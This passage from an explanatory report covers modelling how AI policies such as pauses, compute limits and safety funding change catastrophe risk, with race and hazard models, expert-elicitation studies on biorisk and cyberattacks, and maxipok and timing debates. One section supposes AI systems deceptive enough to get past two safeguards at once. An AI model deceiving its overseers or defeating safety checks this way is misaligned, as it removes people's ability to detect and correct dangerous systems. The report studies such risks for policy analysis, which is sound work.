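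If a pause cuts the chance of inadequate research by a quarter, the probability of adequate research rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 19.9% to 17.4%. If the pause instead multiplies the odds of adequate research by 1.56, the probability rises only to 0.28. The risk is then 19.95% with a pause and 19.92% without, so the pessimist should narrowly prefer to continue. Asking the pessimist directly for the probability of adequate research after a pause would avoid having to choose between these two calculations.

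### Safety research against capability

MTAIR compared the date when safety research succeeds with the date when HLMI arrives. The simplest version of this race gives each side a constant chance of finishing per year, so both waiting times follow exponential distributions. Suppose safety research needs 10 years on average and capability research needs 8. The chance that safety research finishes first is its yearly rate divided by the sum of the two rates:

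(1/10) / (1/10 + 1/8) = 44%

| Policy | Chance that safety research finishes first |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| Capability research halts for two years | 55% |
| The same halt, with safety research at half speed meanwhile | 50% |
| Safety funding doubles | 50% |
| A compute limit slows capability research by a fifth | 50% |

During a two-year halt, safety research has a 1 − e^(−0.2) = 18% chance of finishing. If it doesn't, the race resumes with the original 44% chance, so its total chance of success is 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.44 = 55%. Safety research might slow down during the halt if, for example, researchers need new frontier models to study. At half speed, its chance of finishing within the two years is 10%, and about half the halt's benefit disappears.

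The funding calculation uses an **elasticity** of 0.3, which means that 1% more money makes research about 0.3% faster. Doubling the money multiplies the speed by about 1.23 (2^0.3), and it would take about ten times the money to double the speed. If the money goes only to interpretability, 1.23 may be too high, because slower progress in the rest of safety research could still delay a solution.

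The odds of winning the race are the ratio of the two sides' rates, so a change in either side's speed multiplies the odds. A halt instead multiplies the probability of losing, here by e^(−0.2) = 0.82. Neither form gives a halt the same effect for everyone, because the 0.82 depends on how fast safety research goes.

For a pessimist who thinks safety research needs 50 years on average, the chance of winning is 14%, and a two-year halt raises it only to 17%. A modeller who copied the multiplier of 0.82 into the pessimist's model would get 29%.

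The exponential distribution is convenient, but it implies that a research programme is no closer to success after nine years than on its first day. If researchers make steady progress towards a known goal, a bell curve may be more realistic. With the same average dates and a standard deviation of two years for each, safety research finishes first 24% of the time without a halt and 50% with one. The halt now adds 26 percentage points instead of 10, because safety research that would otherwise finish late is more often late by less than the two years the halt provides.

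### Delays and accumulating hazard

A model can also let risk fall gradually as safety research advances, instead of tying it to a single event such as winning or losing a race. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), the risk of launching superintelligence declines each year that people wait. A modeller can use the rate of decline to convert a change in launch date into a multiplier on the risk. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, a delay of 3.4 years cuts the risk by 30%. If it removes only 3% a year, the same cut takes almost 12 years.

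A model of this kind counts the danger at launch but not the danger from AI systems that already exist while people wait. The economist Li Gan includes both. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period between AI that can automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at almost all cognitive tasks. The monthly hazard is:

(state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*)

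**State hazard** comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and **step hazard** comes from advancing to a more capable model. A pause stops step hazard but not state hazard. The stock of safety knowledge, *S*, reduces both. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), where *H* is the total hazard over all months.

A pause therefore has two effects on *H*. It adds months of exposure to existing systems, and it builds up knowledge that reduces all later hazard. If a pause of *δ* months adds knowledge at a rate *r* per month, and development then follows its old path, the new total is:

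*H*′ = *H* + [(1 − e^(−*rδ*)) / *r*] × (*w* − *rA*)

*w* is the monthly hazard of standing still when the pause begins, and *A* is the hazard that would otherwise lie ahead. The pause reduces risk only if *rA*, the later hazard that a month's research removes, exceeds *w*. In Gan's scenario, the whole period takes 18 months at full speed and carries the AI Futures Project's 75% risk, so *H* is 1.386. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.018 of hazard and reduces the later hazard to 0.493. The total hazard falls to 0.511, which gives a 40% risk.

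Gan chose the productivity of safety research to produce the 40% figure, so the model does not predict it. The AI Futures Project had given this figure for a cap on each company's risk, not for a pause. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which uses the same calibration, also describes applying the figure to a pause as a modelling assumption. The resulting estimate, that a month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, therefore depends on applying a guess about a risk cap to a pause.

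The model is more useful for comparing pause designs. Gan assumes that safety knowledge grows at half its usual speed if developers give customers all the computing power freed by the pause and also stop dedicated safety research. By the formula above, the risk after a 12-month pause is then 57%. If developers move the freed computing power into safety research instead, knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast as usual, and Gan reports a risk of 15%.

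The effect of a pause also depends on when it begins. Near the end of the 18 months, the existing systems are already dangerous, and less development remains that new knowledge could make safer. With safety research at its usual speed, a pause that begins after month 15.9 raises the risk.

A pause may also delay dangerous AI by much less than its own length. In Gan's scenario, computing power keeps doubling every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of computing power. Suppose a developer halts at the start for 12 months, then devotes half of its computing power to capability research, as usual. Its computing power would have quadrupled during the halt, so by Gan's equations it would need about 11 months to finish instead of 18. The halt would delay the endpoint by only about five months.

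To keep the full year of delay, the developer would have to devote an eighth of its computing power to capability research when it restarts, instead of half. A modeller who encodes a pause as a date shift must therefore specify what happens to hardware during the pause and how fast development may resume afterwards.

Compute limits raise similar questions about the baseline. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research. That leaves 5% for capability research, but the group assumes the safety work would advance capabilities as much as using another 5% for capability research would.

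In Gan's scenario, companies normally spend 50% on capability research. For a given total amount of computing power and a given level of AI capability, a limit that cuts this to 5% would reduce the speed of capability research to 32% of normal, or 45% counting the spillover from safety work. The safety share rises from 5% to 25%, which makes safety knowledge grow 1.6 times as fast. A modeller therefore needs one arrow from the limit to the speed of capability research and another to the growth rate of safety knowledge.

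### From announcement to effect

All these effects assume that the policy is in force and that developers obey it. For a policy that someone has only proposed, the expected cut in risk is the probability that a government adopts it, times the level of compliance, times the cut it would achieve with full compliance. Suppose these are 0.3, 0.6 and 40%:

0.3 × 0.6 × 40% = 7.2%

If the original risk is 20%, full compliance would lower it to 12%, but the expected risk after the policy is proposed is 18.6%. A legislature that can adopt the policy by itself should leave out the 0.3 probability of adoption and expect a 24% relative reduction in risk.

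The compliance figure in this calculation needs a precise definition. It could be the probability that everyone complies, if the policy has no benefit otherwise. For instance, if five developers each comply independently with a probability of 0.9, the probability that all five comply is 0.59. The figure could also be the share of dangerous activity that the policy covers, if the benefit rises in proportion to that share. But it shouldn't simply be the share of companies that comply, because the companies that evade a rule may be the most dangerous.

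A company can also comply with the wording of a rule while weakening its effect. The AI Futures Project warns that before a pause, companies might generate large amounts of training data to use later. Under a rule that reserves computing power for customers, a company might get an outside firm to generate training data and send it back. The group proposes giving auditors extensive access to the companies to catch such evasion. A modeller who leaves this behaviour out of the compliance figure should reduce the 40% instead.

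Compliance may also change over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed by two rival countries, one of them six months behind. If the leading country stopped and the trailing country secretly continued, the trailing country would initially need 12 months to catch up. Two years into the pause, it would need only 5.7 months because computing power keeps growing. Each country therefore has less time to respond to cheating as the pause goes on, so deterring it takes more monitoring.

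In Gan's example, both countries have reason to keep the agreement for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement not worth making. These figures depend on assumed national payoffs and a fixed 12-month response time for one side. Still, a modeller has good reason to make compliance depend on monitoring and on the length of the pause, instead of entering the same value, 0.6, for every year.

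### Several policies at once

If policies act independently, a model should multiply together the fractions of risk that each one leaves. Suppose that interpretability funding cuts risk by 20%, a compute limit by 30% and a pause by 40%. Together they leave 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 34% of the original risk, a cut of 66%. Adding the three percentages would wrongly give a cut of 90%. If the original risk is 20%, the pause removes 8 percentage points by itself but only 4.5 if the other two policies are already in place.

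One policy may also change the effect of another. In the race between safety and capability research, a two-year halt adds 10 percentage points to the chance that safety research wins, and doubling its funding adds 5. Together they add 16, slightly more than the sum, because better-funded researchers get more done during the halt. Combining the halt with the compute limit adds slightly less than the sum of their separate effects. A model of the race produces these interactions automatically, whereas a modeller who just multiplies reported cuts has to add the interactions by hand.

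For several causes of one event, a common shortcut is the **noisy-OR gate**. Unlike in an ordinary OR gate, a cause *i* that is present doesn't always produce the event, but does so with its own probability *w*ᵢ, independently of the others:

P(event) = 1 − (1 − *w*₁)(1 − *w*₂)…(1 − *w*ₙ)

With ten yes-or-no causes, the modeller needs ten probabilities instead of the 1,024 in a full table. A policy can make a cause less likely to be present, or lower its *w*.

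The gate works for safeguards too. Suppose ordinary testing detects 60% of dangerous AI systems, and interpretability tools independently detect 30%. Together they detect 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 72%. If more funding raises the figure for interpretability from 30% to 50%, the total rises by only 8 percentage points, to 80%, because ordinary testing already catches 60% of the additional systems the tools detect.

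Returns also diminish within a single policy. Under Gan's assumptions, moving all of a company's computing power into safety research would give that research 20 times as much as before, but safety knowledge would grow only 2.7 times as fast.

Assuming independence is no safer here than in the ASI-PATH tree. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers learn from their failures, so the hundredth attempt may be more likely to succeed than the first. It recommends methods that represent dependence explicitly, such as a Bayesian network with a node for the shared cause, or a **copula**, a function that combines separate probabilities into a joint one with a chosen degree of dependence, without specifying a cause.

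Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous systems. If their failures are independent, 1% of dangerous systems get past both. Now suppose that 5% of dangerous systems are so good at deception that they defeat both safeguards, and that the remaining failures are independent. Each safeguard still misses 10% overall, but 5.3% of dangerous systems now get past both.

A copula could reproduce the 5.3% combined failure rate, but it couldn't show what would happen if a policy made deceptive systems rarer. For that, the modeller needs a node for deception with arrows to both safeguards. The node also lets the modeller compare ways to spend money. A third safeguard with the same weakness would lower the combined failure rate only to 5.0%, while halving the share of highly deceptive systems would lower it to about 2.8%.

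## Where estimates of effectiveness come from

All the encodings in the previous section need a number for the policy's effect. For most AI policies nobody can measure that effect, because no AI catastrophe has happened and there are no rates to compare with and without the policy. Most published figures therefore come from panels of experts and forecasters. Some researchers ask a panel about the final outcome, and others ask about many small steps leading to it and combine the answers.

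### Forecasts with and without a safeguard

The simplest approach is to ask each expert to estimate the risk twice, once without the policy and once with it. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) did this for human-caused epidemics, with or without AI involvement, in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. They also asked how more capable large language models (LLMs) would change the risk. The panel had 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study. The panel estimated the probability that such an epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028.

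| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| No special assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards in place | 0.4% |

Under one safeguard, AI companies keep their leading models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). Under the other, major economies legally require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

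Together the safeguards cut the total risk by 68%, or the risk added by AI by 89%. Suppose a modeller thinks AI would raise the total risk to 5% instead of the estimated 1.25%. Applying the 68% cut would lower the total to 1.6%, while applying the 89% cut to the added risk would lower it to 0.8%. The 89% figure suits the safeguards on AI models, which affect only the risk AI adds. But screening also stops people who don't use AI, so neither figure quite fits the combined safeguards.

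The design avoids part of the problem with conditional forecasts. The experts assumed the same AI capability with and without the safeguards, so they had no reason to take a screening law as a sign that AI had become more dangerous. They might still have taken the law as a sign of something else, such as a foiled attack.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* covers far more risks but is much vaguer about policy. It surveyed 272 experts, who estimated the probability that each of 24 AI risks would have catastrophic results by 2030, both under "business as usual" and if governments and organizations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With those efforts, five stayed above 10%, including dangerous AI capabilities and the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks.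 All 24 stayed above 5%, so a risk that started at 10% fell by less than half.

Entering that estimate as the effect of a pause or a compute limit would be a mistake, because the scenario doesn't specify a policy. One expert may have pictured safety tests and another a licensing law. "Catastrophic" is also a broad category here, since it includes $100 billion in damage.

### A laboratory trial that forecasters could get wrong

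Forecasts of an epidemic in 2028 are hard to score, but researchers can test forecasts of a step toward one. The nonprofit Active Site ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had LLMs from mid-2025, some without biosecurity safeguards. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people beforehand what share of each group would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Thirty were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists.

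| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |

The trial found no statistically significant benefit from LLMs, and the people who knew most about viruses made the worst predictions. This is a weak reason to give superforecasters more weight, because the groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance.

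The earlier panel had made the opposite mistake about test scores. Most of its members thought AI would not match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. This error and the experts' premature forecast of practical help for novices both affect the estimated value of a safeguard, which can only remove help that the AI would otherwise give. If mid-2025 models gave novices no help, restricting those models did little to reduce this risk. Later models may be much more useful, and AI may also be much more useful to trained biologists.

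Parry and colleagues also reported that if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with LLMs and 5% without, the median forecast of a major outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. (An outbreak also counted as major if it caused $1 trillion in damage, even with fewer deaths.) A safeguard that removed the whole fivefold gain in laboratory success would cut novices' success rate by 80%, but by these forecasts it would cut the risk of a major outbreak by 57%, so a modeller who applied the 80% to the outbreak risk would overstate the benefit.

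The actual result changed forecasts only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Before the trial, the middle half of forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread.

Two people whose risk estimates differ by a factor of 200 might both think that screening would halve the risk. The modeller should therefore calculate the change for each person before averaging. Otherwise, the differences between people could hide the effect, since no plausible safeguard changes the risk by a factor of 200.

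Comparing the median risk estimates with and without a policy can hide how much benefit individual experts expect from it. Suppose three experts put the risk at 1%, 2% and 6% without the policy, and at 1%, 1.9% and 1% with it. The median risk falls by one percentage point, from 2% to 1%. But the benefits the experts expect are 0, 0.1 and 5 points, which have a median of 0.1 and a mean of 1.7.

### Estimates built from small steps

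The research organization SaferAI divides a cyberattack into steps and asks how much AI helps with each. It started with a pilot on a single step, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). Cybersecurity experts estimated how likely a criminal group was to create working malware with an AI's help. They saw five puzzles from Cybench, a hacking benchmark, and gave a probability for each, assuming it was the hardest puzzle the AI could solve.

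The researchers supplied a baseline of 25% without AI. The experts' estimates rose to 30–35% with the LLMs of the time and 40–65% with an LLM that could solve the hardest puzzles, but the experts disagreed widely. Of the twenty people invited, only seven answered every question, and the researchers dropped two people's answers because those two had misread what they were asked.

The full version came at the end of the year. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models, from simple phishing to espionage by states. Each multiplies four quantities to get the expected annual damage:

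Annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the probabilities for each step of the attack. For each expert, the computer draws every factor from that expert's own answers. A pessimist's answers are therefore multiplied only with each other, whereas the 2023 Analytica model mixed answers from different reviewers.

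Collecting estimates from experts takes a lot of work. For its model of ransomware attacks on small companies, SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each estimated ten factors at five levels of AI capability, giving a range and a reason for each of the 50 estimates, and revised them after a discussion. For its other eight risk models, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an LLM, to simulate five different cybersecurity experts.

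For the ransomware model, SaferAI had estimates from both human experts and an LLM. The LLM's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Such errors compound when a model multiplies its factors. If three estimates are each 40% too low, their product is 78% too low. In some cases, the experts' estimates of how much AI increased total damage were more than ten times the LLM's.

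In two of the nine models, the AI of late 2025 appeared to *reduce* the damage. Murray and colleagues traced this partly to the LLM's view that clumsy AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way, and partly to the ranges it gave. The model calculates the average of a quantity as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the most likely damage is 10, in a range from 5 to 60. The average is 17.5. If the LLM keeps 10 as the most likely value but gives a range from 5 to 15, the average drops to 10. This 43% fall is as large as the effect of a good policy, but it comes entirely from the narrower range.

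These models estimate what AI adds to an attack, but they don't estimate how much a policy would reduce the damage. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI, and they leave out new defences. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the AI's safeguards. Suppose AI raises annual damage from $100 million to $300 million, and better safeguards keep half the attackers from using it. The safeguards remove half of the $200 million that AI added, so annual damage falls to $200 million. Halving the whole $300 million would overstate the benefit, because the blocked attackers can still do what they did before.

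Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet. They think the models are more useful for comparing risks and deciding which defences to work on first.

### Many narrow questions or one direct one?

Some researchers doubt that all these small questions improve the answer. A modeller could instead describe an AI system to cybersecurity experts and ask how much damage they expect it to cause in a year.

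One reason to ask experts for the total directly is that they can allow for reactions that multiplying the estimates for each step leaves out. Attacks might increase sharply if one kind turned out to be very profitable. Companies losing a lot of money would improve their defences, and governments might step in. Software makers could use the same AI to find and fix their own flaws. Any of these could change the total more than a better estimate of one step would. Experts who have used the system also know things about it that a benchmark score doesn't capture.

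The case for narrow questions is that they are easier to think about, and that a broad question lets each expert imagine a different scenario. Older research also suggests that people judge a quantity better when they split it into parts, though this may not apply to AI. However, the experts in SaferAI's pilot misread even a narrow question.

Narrow questions tend to produce more agreement among experts, but this isn't a good reason to prefer them. If experts agree about every step and still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine. A modeller who multiplies the agreed numbers is choosing one way to combine them without asking the experts.

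Narrow questions help in choosing a policy because they show where the policy acts. If most of the added damage comes from new attackers, better defences at companies that are already frequent targets may not be the best use of money. A direct question about total damage doesn't provide this guidance, but it can include the policy, as the epidemic study did.

It would make sense to use both the model's estimate of a policy's effect and experts' direct estimates. Suppose experts think a policy would halve the chance that an attack succeeds. The model multiplies its inputs together, so it halves the damage too. If the same experts say directly that the policy would cut damage by only a third, the modeller should ask why. Perhaps they expect attackers to try more often when fewer attempts succeed, which would mean the model needs an arrow from the chance of success to the number of attempts.

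MTAIR's plan was to settle what the terms meant before asking for any numbers. That would help with either kind of question.

### Turning money into a change in risk

A funder also needs to estimate how much a grant would affect the policy or the research. Suppose a $2 million campaign raises the chance that the major economies and AI companies adopt both epidemic safeguards by one percentage point. If AI has already enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza, the safeguards lower the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points, using the experts' medians. The campaign then lowers the expected annual risk by 0.0085 percentage points.

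An epidemic in that study kills at least 100,000 people, so the campaign prevents about 8.5 expected deaths a year, or 85 over ten years if nothing else changes. The cost is about $23,500 per death prevented. If there is only a 20% chance that AI becomes that helpful, and the safeguards do nothing otherwise, the cost rises to about $118,000 per death prevented.

The panel supplied the 0.85 points, but the one-point gain from the campaign is invented. The cost per death depends equally on both. A real funder would have to guess the campaign's gain from the record of earlier campaigns, or ask another panel.

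Research grants affect risk through a longer chain of steps. The money pays for researchers, the researchers produce results, and the risk changes only if developers use those results. A model that stops at the number of researcher-years can still compare two training programmes that produce similar researchers. Comparing a training programme with a pause requires an estimate of how much risk a researcher-year removes, and that estimate again comes from somebody's judgement.

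### Estimates that no event will settle

We have no record of outcomes against which to check estimates of an AI policy's effect, as we do for a weather forecaster's 30% chance of rain, and there will never be a complete one. If governments pause AI development, nobody will see what would have happened without the pause. The outcome that does occur is only one case, which can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 12% one.

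Fields differ in how much they can learn from the past. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* could start from known attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts this with biological risk, where there is no comparable database and a panel must reason about attacks that have never happened. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) is more optimistic, and cites Bayesian networks that experts built for ecological damage and ship collisions with little or no field data. But investigators can compare a ship-collision model with some real collisions, while human extinction has no past cases to compare a model with.

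It may be better not to give a number for some risks. Participants at a 2025 meeting on AI risk tiers took this view, according to AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford. They wanted numbers where modelling was possible, and systematic scenario descriptions where the error bars were unacceptably large. This approach is honest about uncertainty, but a choice between policies still depends on how likely people think each scenario is.

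*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed a way to reward careful answers without waiting for the outcome. In **reciprocal scoring**, the organizers divide very accurate forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. The forecasters learn their scores within days. If they can't collude, and they expect the others to think hard, their best strategy is to think hard too and give their honest estimate. The method also works for questions that no event could settle, such as which policy would reduce a risk the most.

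Both teams may score well and still be wrong in the same way. If all the forecasters have read the same essays in favour of a pause, each team will correctly predict the other's enthusiasm. Karger and colleagues call such scores a silver standard, and want to use them alongside questions whose answers can be checked and trust them only where they help predict real outcomes.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. About 42% of the experts had attended effective altruism meetups, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This doesn't show which group was right, but it affects how much a policy appears to achieve. Cutting the risk by a third would lower it by one percentage point on the experts'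 median estimate and by about 0.13 points on the superforecasters'.

The wording of a question can matter even more. When researchers asked members of the public about the probability of extinction, the median answer was 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller, in another. The difference may have come from asking for odds instead of a percentage, or from the example probabilities given with the question.

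Experts' estimates may be steadier than the public's, but experts see example figures too. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were exactly 5%. In SaferAI's pilot, every expert started from a supplied baseline of 25% and might have answered differently if the baseline had been 10%.

A modeller can test for this with little effort. In the pause example, half the panel could give the risk with and without a pause as percentages, and the other half could give it as odds. If the two halves give very different levels of risk but agree that a pause removes about a tenth of it, the modeller can be more confident in the tenth than in either level.

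## Minimizing the chance of catastrophe versus maximizing expected value

Suppose the two halves of such a panel agree that a pause removes a tenth of the risk but disagree about how large the risk is. A decision-maker who only wants to make catastrophe less likely can choose the pause despite this disagreement. One who also considers the downsides of a pause first needs to know how large the risk is, because removing a tenth of a large risk may outweigh those downsides when removing a tenth of a small one doesn't.

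These two people put different quantities in the utility node. The first minimizes P(catastrophe | *d*), as in the pause example, while the second maximizes expected value, which includes other costs and benefits as well as catastrophes.

### What the probability of catastrophe leaves out

Someone who minimizes the probability of an AI catastrophe ignores everything good that AI might do. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, as Bostrom points out, and advanced AI might prevent many of these deaths. If only catastrophes matter, the deaths that AI might have prevented during a ten-year delay don't count against delaying. The best option is never to build advanced AI, since that reduces the probability of an AI catastrophe to zero.

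AI might also reduce other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. Suppose these carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and successful AI would remove them. In the pause example, continuing carries an 11.76% risk from AI. If AI is never built, the cumulative risk from the other dangers stays below that figure for the first 125 years and exceeds it afterward. Whether never building AI is the safest option therefore depends on which dangers the model includes and on its time horizon.

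The length of the period can also make delay look like prevention. If a model stops in 2050, a policy that moves a catastrophe from 2049 to 2051 counts as preventing it.

A yes-or-no catastrophe node also treats all catastrophes as equally bad. Suppose one policy leaves a 10% chance of an accident that kills a tenth of humanity, and another leaves a 5% chance of extinction. Someone minimizing the probability of catastrophe would choose the second policy, although its expected death toll is five times as high.

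### How much a pause may cost

Expected value can include all of this, but someone has to supply the values. In the pause example, let a good future be worth 1 and a catastrophe 0, and suppose a pause costs a fraction *k* of the value of a good future. Continuing is worth 1 − 0.1176 = 0.8824, and pausing is worth (1 − 0.1088) × (1 − *k*). Pausing is better only if

*k* < (0.1176 − 0.1088) / (1 − 0.1088) = 0.99%

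Now suppose every probability of catastrophe is ten times lower, so that the risk is 1.176% with continued development and 1.088% with a pause. The pause removes the same share of the risk as before, and someone minimizing risk would still choose it. But the limit on *k* falls to 0.09%.

The value of *k* depends heavily on whose future counts and for how long.

### Maxipok and its premises

In the 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk matters far more than developing technology quickly. He took an **impersonal** view, which counts all the people who might ever live. On this view, he later wrote, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make existential catastrophe less likely. He called the resulting rule of thumb **maxipok**: maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe.

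The argument needs several premises:

1. If humanity avoids an existential catastrophe, its future could be extremely long and contain a vast number of good lives.
2. Those lives matter as much as present ones, however far away they are in time.
3. An existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all of this value permanently, whereas a delay loses only a small part of it.
4. People can reduce the risk now, and later catastrophes won't soon undo the benefit.
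5. Futures without an existential catastrophe are similar enough in value that the probability of reaching one is the main thing to improve.

If a good future lasts a billion years and every year counts equally, a one-year pause loses one billionth of that future's value. The pause in the example would be worthwhile even if it lasted almost ten million years. Under these premises, minimizing existential risk and maximizing expected value nearly always lead to the same choice.

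Maxipok doesn't favour banning AI forever. Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, so a permanent ban could itself be one. A modeller applying maxipok therefore can't just minimize the probability that AI causes a disaster.

Someone who discounts the future rejects the second premise. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a one-year pause reduces the value of a future that begins with advanced AI by about 3%, which is three times the limit in the pause example. Others reject the premise because they don't think creating additional happy people is a reason to act, or because they feel stronger obligations to people who already exist.

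The fourth premise matters just as much. If, after AI arrives, other dangers carry a 1% risk of extinction every year forever, humanity's future lasts an average of 100 years instead of a billion. The longest worthwhile pause then falls from almost ten million years to about one year.

Critics of maxipok can also reject the fifth premise, because a future without extinction might be wonderful or merely tolerable. Bostrom himself lists the danger that enforcing a pause would create a powerful control apparatus and push society towards totalitarianism. If this made the average surviving future 2% worse, pausing would be worth 0.8734 and continuing 0.8824. Maxipok would still favour the pause if none of these futures counted as an existential catastrophe. Unlike the loss from a delay, this 2% loss doesn't become negligible when the future is very long, because it applies to every year.

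### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence takes the opposite, **person-affecting** view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Its simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy whenever

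(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

so any risk below 97% is acceptable. This depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If successful AI extended life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%.

A choice between now and never also leaves out the option of waiting for safer AI. Bostrom therefore lets the risk fall at a continuous rate *r* as safety research advances. People meanwhile die at a yearly rate *m*₀ = 1/40, which falls to *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. Expected life-years are highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

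*p** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

or immediately, if the risk is already lower. In the 2021 post *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder considers a similar choice for humanity as a whole, in which waiting exposes everyone to other existential dangers. If these carry a yearly hazard *h* and a successful launch removes them, the chance that humanity survives is highest if the launch happens when the AI risk has fallen to *h* / (*h* + *r*). The table applies both formulas to an AI risk that starts at 50%, with *h* = 0.1%.

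| Share of AI risk that safety research removes each year | Best wait for life expectancy of people alive today | Risk at launch | Best wait for humanity's survival | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 170 years | 9.0% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 38 years | 0.94% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% | 8.4 years | 0.14% |

The two objectives give very different dates even with the same beliefs about AI. For people alive today, waiting is most useful when progress in reducing the risk is neither very slow nor very fast. If progress is very slow, most of them will die before the risk has fallen much, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

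Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. By the formula above, launching at 3.2% risk would be best if safety research removed 3% of the risk each year. He also worried that it is rational for selfish actors to accept larger gambles, so spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk. A better technique could lead such an actor to launch at a risk that humanity as a whole should refuse.

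In the pause example, Bostrom's life expectancies imply that people alive today would lose more expected years of life than they gained if the pause lasted longer than about five months. If all the risks were ten times lower, the limit would be about two weeks. The limit under the premises of "Astronomical Waste" is almost ten million years.

The best date also depends on how people value the extra years. Bostrom's formulas give these waits when the risk starts at 50% and safety research removes 10% of it each year:

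| Quality of life after AI | No discounting | 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| The same as now | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |

Discounting has opposite effects in the two rows. If AI only makes life longer, most of its benefits are centuries away, so an impatient person cares less about them and more about not dying soon. If AI also makes life much better, an impatient person wants the improvement sooner. But even if life became infinitely better, the best wait at the 3% discount rate would still be 3.6 years, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy what follows.

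Bostrom also considers people who wouldn't bet their remaining years on an even chance of doubling or losing them. The best launch date is somewhat later for them because of this aversion to risk. The old and the seriously ill should prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy, because they are less likely to survive a delay.

The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have a system they could launch, because researchers can then study that system directly. His more detailed models therefore often favour developing AI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. In the pause example, the gain in safety research would then depend on the stage of development when the pause began.

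In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström read the paper as mostly arguing for a rush to superintelligence, a position he called abhorrent in present circumstances. One commenter worried that people would quote the calculation to support acceleration, even though it leaves out almost all the moral and practical problems. Existing people also care about more than their own lifespans. A parent might refuse a gamble that improves their life expectancy because it could kill their children, or because they want humanity to continue.

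Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct all things considered, but that it might form part of a more plausible view. He had planned to analyse timing from the impersonal perspective too, but left that out to keep the paper from getting even longer. The 97% figure is therefore the answer to a narrow question about life expectancy, and a government that also cares about future generations shouldn't use it as a limit on acceptable risk.

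### How much risk is economic growth worth?

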